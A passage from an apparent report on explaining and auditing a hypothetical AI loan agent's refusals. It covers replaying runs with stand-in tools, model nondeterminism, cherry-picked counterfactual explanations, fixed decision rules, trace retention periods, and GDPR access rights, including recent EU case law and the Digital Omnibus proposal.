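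If the agent re-runs the decision with live tools, it will get today's figures when it requests the credit file again. It may also have real-world effects, such as sending a second refusal letter or leaving another enquiry on the applicant's credit file. The lender should instead connect the agent to stand-in tools that return the saved replies and change nothing outside the test. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of replies is not enough, because the agent may ask for something it did not request the first time. The lender could stop such runs and report them separately. Before each new run, it must also undo any changes the agent made in the test environment. This approach requires developers to build a stand-in for every tool and update it whenever the real one changes.

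Retired models are harder to deal with. Once the vendor withdraws the model, the lender can test only its successor, whose behaviour is no evidence of why the old model refused. There are three remedies:

- The lender can run the tests straight after each refusal in the band, at the cost of at least 40 extra model calls for each one.
- It can negotiate continued access to the old version, which the vendor may refuse or charge for.
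- It can use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, but then it needs its own hardware and people to run it.

The first option is the most practical for a lender that depends on a vendor. The loan decision needs only one short model call, and a lender that tests before sending the letter can get the reasons right the first time.

Long runs tend to diverge early. If an agent opens different documents at the third step, the remaining steps no longer repeat the original. Even when a re-run reaches the same decision, the agent may have taken different steps. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one of these cases, it quarantined a faulty trade record all three times, but called the tool for alerting a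 human only once.

The lender can fix this by starting each repetition from the saved input to the last model call, which is entry 6 in the loan log. Every repetition then begins with the same text and takes much less computation than a full run. However, this does not test the agent's earlier choices. If the agent opens employment notes only for some kinds of applicant, starting from entry 6 will never reveal it. A regulator investigating discrimination would want full runs as well.

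### Getting the same output twice

A model may answer differently when re-run with identical text and settings. One cause is sampling, the random choice among likely next words. Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring word, but in practice the output can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of the same test at temperature zero.

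Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why re-running a model on the same input can give a different result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The lender's result can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server was.

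Most of these differences are tiny, but some change a word, and every later word depends on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that outputs vary more as they get longer, which makes models that write long reasoning harder to reproduce. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, when sampling is on, rounding has a significant effect on words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of word is uncertain, and almost none on words near 0 or 1. Small changes to a prompt's wording also matter most in close cases. Mayne and colleagues reworded one prompt 50 times and found that a model's predictions stayed stable except close to the boundary between its two answers. An application in the band of judgement is likely to be close to such a boundary.

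The technical remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This used to be expensive, but the cost is falling:

- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request in this mode cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing any part that might differ between runs, so that only requests needing exact repetition carry the extra cost.
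- *CoRun* (2026), from August, measured losses of up to 74% in the work a server could handle with the usual method.
- In November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, got the time per word (strictly, per token) down to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing methods.

A lender still cannot assume that re-running a decision will repeat it exactly. *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes the program's batch-invariance mode as a beta version and lists the downloadable models on which developers have tested it. *Vosti* (2026) reports that this mode and its equivalent in a rival program, SGLang, still produced mismatches when the researchers varied how the server divided and reused its work. A lender that uses a vendor's service usually has no control over any of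 this.

The lender does not need exact repetition to test the note. Statistics can account for variation between runs if there are enough of them and the two versions run under the same conditions, preferably in alternation so that a busy server affects both equally. Exact repetition can check whether the recorded input produces the recorded output, which would help an auditor who suspects that someone invented a log, but only if the original decision also ran in the exact mode.

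Twenty exact repetitions of the loan decision would give the lender 20 identical refusals and hide the fact that the agent sometimes approves the same application. To discover this, the lender would have to vary the seed or, if sampling is off, make trivial changes to the wording.

### Can the lender choose a convenient explanation?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) object to explanations that an organisation produces after making a decision. A bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank. If several explanations are equally defensible, the bank can pick the one that is hardest to challenge.

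A decision usually has many counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt and colleagues used a standard set of German credit data with 20 facts about each person, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. For a typical person about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other, so a bank can also influence its explanations through its choice of model. In their view, a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that an expert could discover.

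In the example of the wrong notice, the lender had three true counterfactuals from its policy and a fourth statement, about the note, that it might have preferred to withhold. By choosing the counterfactual about the instalment, it could have given the applicant correct figures and still hidden the reason most open to challenge.

An outsider would struggle to notice that a provider had cherry-picked its explanation. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender that tells a woman she needed more income and two more years of work to get a loan, when being male would also have been enough. They simulated a provider that claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but avoided any involving sex or family status. An auditor who knew the stated procedure found nothing wrong in ten cases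 and eight problems in 100. Without access to the procedure, detection was practically impossible.

One way to address this is to remove the choice in advance. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose their full procedure, that random seeds be fixed beforehand by policy, and that sectors such as banking agree on common standards. Before any application arrives, the lender could decide to test every document the agent opened, run each version 20 times, and report every factor that passes a stated threshold. Hinns and colleagues concede that a provider could still do extra runs in secret and discard the results.

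A good action log makes both kinds of concealment harder. It sets the list of things to test, so a lender whose log includes the employment note can't credibly leave the note out of its tests. If the test environment adds every re-run to the same tamper-evident log, discarded runs also remain visible. The lender could still experiment on a separate copy of the agent, but it would have to deliberately deceive the regulator.

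Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner ignore the provider's explanations and query the system directly. This is good advice for a regulator, and the saved inputs and stand-in tools would make it possible. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) mentions the more drastic option of making providers publish their models, so that anyone could check an explanation against the model. Neither option replaces the notice, because an examiner can't investigate every refusal and the law entitles each applicant to reasons now.

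The objection is also weaker when the lender tests a named factor than when it searches for "the" explanation. Whether removing the note raises the approval rate is a factual question, and an honest examiner would get a similar answer to the lender's. But the objection still has some force when the lender ranks its reasons, because the ranking depends on which changes the lender compares. The note may look more important than a €10 cut in the instalment but less important than a €90 cut.

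### Letting a fixed rule decide

When nobody is willing to trust the organisation's discretion, Bordt and colleagues favour simple models that people can understand directly. A lender, for example, could use the agent only to collect the documents and extract the figures, and let a fixed rule approve or refuse the application.

Suppose the lender replaced the band with a single limit of 37%. Payments could then take up to €888 of the applicant's income, and the rule would refuse the loan at €930. An instalment of €268 would have been low enough to meet the limit. The lender could calculate this without running a model and would get the same result every time, even years after the vendor had retired the model. The employment note could not affect the outcome, because the rule does not use it.

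The rule would not remove every source of error. If the agent misread the applicant's income, the rule would be applied to the wrong figure, so the lender would still have to log where each figure came from. The agent might also need to use judgement to establish the facts. If the rule refused applicants with an "unstable employment history", the agent would have to decide what counts as unstable, and the lender would again need re-runs to explain that choice. The rule's inputs should therefore be things a clerk can check against a document, such as dates and amounts.

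The lender mainly loses flexibility. An applicant at 37.1% is refused however strong the rest of the file is, and one at 36.9% gets a loan despite warning signs that a loan officer would have noticed. A note in the applicant's favour can't change the result either. The lender may refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who won't.

The system Guda and colleagues describe made a similar trade-off by sending cases that did not fit its fixed fields to human reviewers, who took up to a week. The invented lender could likewise let its rule decide cases below 35% and above 40% and send the rest to a clerk. That would take more staff time, and the clerk's reasons might be incomplete too, but the applicant would have someone to question about the note.

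## How long to keep traces and who may see them

The lender can re-run the refused application only while it still has the credit file, the lending policy and the employment note as the agent read them that morning. Once it deletes them, it can no longer establish what part the note played. But if it keeps them forever, it builds up an archive of private details about thousands of people, which the GDPR forbids without a good reason. No general rule sets how long to keep the whole trace of an agent's run, so the lender has to work out a period from rules written for other records.

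### Minimum periods and time limits for claims

| Record or claim | Period | When it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act logs, Articles 19 and 26(6) | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Not stated; the date of each entry is the natural choice |
| US consumer credit records, Regulation B | 25 months | When the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
| HIPAA documentation | Six years | When the organisation creates the document or last has it in effect, whichever is later |
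| Medicare Advantage plan records | Ten years | For government inspection, the end of the final contract period or of an audit, whichever is later |
| US broker-dealers' ledgers and daily trade records | Six years, the first two in an easily accessible place | Not stated; in practice, the record's creation |
| US broker-dealers' order records and business communications | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place | The same |
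| High-frequency trading orders in the EU | Five years | When the firm submits the order |
| Lawsuit under ECOA | Five years | The violation |
| Lawsuit under the FCRA | Two years, and never more than five after the violation | When the claimant discovers the violation |
| Damages under the GDPR | Set by national law; three years in Germany | In Germany, the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it or should have |

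Time limits for lawsuits do not oblige anyone to keep records, but they show how long a lender may need its evidence.

The date a period starts can matter as much as its length. If a German applicant learns of a refusal on 10 January 2027, the three-year period starts on 31 December 2027 and runs to the end of 2030, almost four years after the decision. It may start even later if the applicant doesn't discover until afterwards that a note counted against them, though there is usually an outer limit of ten years.

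The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for explaining decisions, because the Act requires logs for monitoring systems and few of the people affected will complain that quickly. A lender that deleted everything after six months would comply with the Act but be unable to explain its decision to an applicant who wrote in the seventh month.

### The limits in the GDPR

Two GDPR principles, however, limit retention. Data minimisation allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation allows it to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed period, so the lender must justify its own. It can't apply the American 25-month period to European applicants just because a single period is easier to manage.

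The Court of Justice applied storage limitation strictly to SCHUFA in December 2023, in a separate judgment from the one on credit scores. SCHUFA kept records of people's discharge from insolvency for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. The Court held that a credit agency may not keep such data longer than the register does. Saved traces can unintentionally undermine this rule, because if an agent read a credit file that mentioned an old insolvency, the lender's trace still contains the entry after the credit agency has deleted it. The lender can argue that it keeps the entry to prove what the agent read, not to assess anyone's credit. That argument fails if staff or agents can look up the entry when the same person applies again.

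France's data protection regulator, CNIL, gave more concrete advice in a 2021 recommendation on logging. It considers six months to a year suitable for most logs of who used a system and what they did, and accepts up to three years where an organisation can show a need, for instance for some internal controls. CNIL had security logs in mind, which hold far less than an agent's trace, so its range is generous for traces. A lender that wants to exceed it should write down why.

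### Why whole traces are risky to keep

A trace includes the full text of the employment note. The note may give an illness as the reason for the employment gap. It may also quote a former manager or mention a partner's salary, though neither person applied for the loan. The credit file and any bank statements name more people.

The reasoning text creates a different risk because it can contain guesses. It might include a guess that the applicant's income "may not last" or that a gap "could be a pregnancy". Such a guess may be false, and nobody at the lender believed it, but the lender now holds it in writing with the applicant's name attached.

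Such material is too long to clean up by hand later. Suppose an average trace takes up 2 MB. As plain text, that is more than 300,000 words, and a clerk reading 250 words a minute would need at least 20 hours to read it. Much of the text would be repeated, because the input to each model call usually includes the earlier steps. The lender should therefore save each document only once, and remove names it does not need from the document before giving it to the agent.

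### A schedule for 40,000 decisions a year

Suppose the lender makes 40,000 decisions a year in a country with the German time limit. Each trace takes up 2 MB and each decision record 10 KB. The lender's complaint history shows that nearly all challenges arrive within a year.

| What the lender keeps | For how long | Added each year | Held at any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision record | Five years | 40,000 × 10 KB = 400 MB | 2 GB |
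| Full trace | One year | 40,000 × 2 MB = 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Hash of each deleted trace | The remaining four years | 40,000 × 32 bytes = 1.28 MB | About 5 MB |
| Traces on hold | Until the dispute ends | 400 × 2 MB = 800 MB | 1.6 GB |

The last row assumes that 1% of decisions lead to a dispute, and that disputes continue for an average of two years past the normal deletion date. The total is about 84 GB. Keeping every trace for five years would take about 400 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk, so storage cost is no reason to delete anything. But an intruder who copied that larger archive would get the traces of 200,000 decisions instead of 40,800.

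The lender keeps the decision record for five years because an applicant can normally sue for almost four, and a claim may reach the lender late. Five years is too short for an applicant who discovers the facts after six, but keeping 40,000 people's records for ten years to meet a few such claims would be hard to justify.

The decision record should include the short log of what the agent opened, when and for what purpose, without the contents. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the city of Rotterdam had deleted information about who received a resident's data after one year but kept the data itself much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless storing the information longer would be an excessive burden, and storing an eight-line log is little burden.

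The one-year limit for keeping traces is the most debatable figure. The lender must be able to show that it complied with the GDPR, and an applicant who sues in the third year will ask about a note that the lender can no longer produce. If the lender re-ran the decision with and without the note at the time of the refusal and saved the results in the decision record, it loses little by deleting the trace. If it tests only when someone complains, it has a good case for keeping traces of refusals in the band of judgement for more than a year, and those of routine approvals for only six months. An American lender has less choice, because the 25-month rule covers everything the agent used to evaluate an application. It would hold about 167 GB of traces at any time.

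After the lender deletes a trace, the hash is useful only for checking whether anyone has altered a surviving copy, such as one the applicant obtained earlier. The lender should add a secret random number to each trace before hashing it, keep that number with the decision record, and delete the hash, number and record together after five years. Until then, it should treat the hash as personal data because the decision record links the hash to the applicant.

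Deletion must not break the hash chain, and it won't if the chained entries contain hashes of documents instead of the documents themselves, as in the loan log. Backups are a more common problem. If the lender encrypts each trace with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every copy unreadable, including the backups. The lender also needs contracts that oblige any model vendor or monitoring company holding copies to delete them on the same schedule.

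A hold suspends deletion when a dispute begins, whether with a complaint, an access request, a regulator's letter or a lawsuit. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records in this way once they have notice of an investigation or a lawsuit. The hold should cover the trace, the agent's version and the policy. If the applicant alleges discrimination, it should also cover the records of comparable applicants, since the applicant's own trace cannot show that the agent treated others better.

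Under Article 18 of the GDPR, applicants can ask the lender to keep data they need for a legal claim. They can ask in time only if they know when the lender will delete the trace, so the refusal letter should give the deletion date.

### Access inside the organisation

Most staff need only the decision record. A clerk handling a complaint can open the trace for that case after entering a reason, which the system logs. Developers can usually find faults by running invented applications or by reading traces from which the lender has removed names and sensitive details.

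The agent should have no access to old traces. If it could search them, it could treat a guess from one application as fact in the next. An applicant who had explained the employment gap might then be refused again because the agent had called their income unstable in an earlier run.

### Whether the applicant can demand the trace

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to access their personal data and receive a copy. The leading case on logs is *Pankki S* (June 2023). An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also a customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, exactly when and why. The bank explained that it had been checking a possible conflict of interest involving a debtor with his surname, but refused to name the staff.

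The Court of Justice held that he had a right to know the dates and purposes of the consultations. He had no general right to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank would then have to take the employees' rights into account.

*Pankki S* concerned people opening files, so applying it to an agent is an inference, but software that reads a file also processes personal data. If the ruling does apply, the refused applicant can ask when and why the agent consulted their data, and the answer would include the note it opened at 10:02:15 to assess the loan. If the refusal letter mentioned only the payment ratio, the applicant could learn from this answer that the agent had also read about the employment gap. An agent has no privacy, so the Court's reason for protecting employees'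 names does not extend to the agent's name or version.

The right to a copy covers more than a list of dates. In a May 2023 case against the Austrian credit information company CRIF (C-487/21), a man had asked for copies of emails and database extracts but received only a summary of his data. The Court held that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the personal data, and that the company must hand over extracts or whole documents where the person needs them to exercise their rights.

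The applicant therefore has no right to the trace itself, but has a right to much of what is in it. The income, the debts and the note are plainly personal data, while the lending policy and the general instructions to the agent are not. Reasoning text is harder to classify. The Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a sentence such as "income may not last" resembles such a comment. But in *YS* (2014) it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. A lender could cite *YS* to withhold a passage that only interprets the policy, but it would struggle to withhold a judgement about the applicant.

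The applicant's right arguably also covers reasoning that the vendor stores on the lender's behalf, even when the contract gives the lender no way to read it, but no court has settled the question.

The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the lender may have to redact names such as the former manager's. The lender normally has a month to answer, and up to two more for complex or numerous requests, so it must be able to extract the applicant's data from a 2 MB file without reading all of it.

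### Abusive requests

Applicants do not have to say why they want their data. In *FT v DW* (October 2023), a patient wanted his dental records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment and might sue. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to a free first copy even though his reason had nothing to do with data protection.

In *Brillen Rottler*, decided on 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU set an outer limit on the right of access. An Austrian resident subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run German optician and sent it an access request 13 days later, which the optician refused (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, the requester then demanded €1,000 in compensation, and the company went to court for a declaration that it owed him nothing. It cited public reports that he systematically made such requests to claim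 money.

The Court held that even a first request can be "excessive", and the company may then refuse it. But the company must prove that the person had an abusive intention, such as creating the conditions for a compensation claim, and was not trying to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A history of similar requests to other companies can count as evidence, though the company must consider all the circumstances.

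The judgment also made it riskier to wrongly refuse an access request. A breach of the right of access can lead to compensation even if the underlying processing was lawful, provided the person proves actual harm and did not mainly cause that harm themselves.

Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* predicts that the ruling will have a limited effect on ordinary requests, and the loan case supports that view. The applicant wanted a loan, was refused, and wants to know whether the data behind the refusal were right. The Court described that purpose as legitimate, and a plan to sue afterwards would not make it illegitimate.

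### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would go further than *Brillen Rottler*. A company could refuse access to someone who abused their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, and it could treat overly broad requests as excessive. The rule on broad requests could affect many honest requests, because an applicant who has never seen an agent's trace can hardly say which parts they want.

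EDRi (2026) objects that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the definition to depend on abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. The study applied the Commission's text to four past workplace disputes, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam, and concluded that an employer could have resisted the drivers' requests by arguing that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The institute has an interest in the outcome, and nobody can know how a court would have ruled.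 But the argument would fit the Commission's wording, and a lender could use it against an applicant who was preparing a discrimination claim.

*Brillen Rottler* leaves much to national courts and the facts of each case, which is why Reed Smith thinks new legislation would still be useful. But companies can already refuse people who make requests only to collect compensation, so the Commission's broader wording would mostly add a defence against people with a real dispute.

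A February draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, replaced the test of purpose with one of "abusive intention". The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, kept that test and appears to drop both the lower burden of proof and the sentence on broad requests. Its examples of abuse include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit and using a right "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A lender already in court might try to invoke the second example against the other side.

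*EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026) reports that that draft had too little support to go before member states' ambassadors in June. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council agreed in October, and Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. Until a new law applies, the lender must answer requests under the current Article 12 and *Brillen Rottler*.

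### A copy and an explanation

The lender has separate duties to give the applicant a copy of their data and to explain the refusal. The copy would not tell the applicant that the note counted against them, and the corrected notice would not let them check the note's wording or see which debts made up the €620. The lender should send the notice in plain language and supply the copy as a separate document.

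Re-runs create more records that the applicant can request. The test results relate to the applicant, so they are probably the applicant's personal data. A lender that tested the note but left the result out of its letter might have to disclose that result if the applicant makes an access request.
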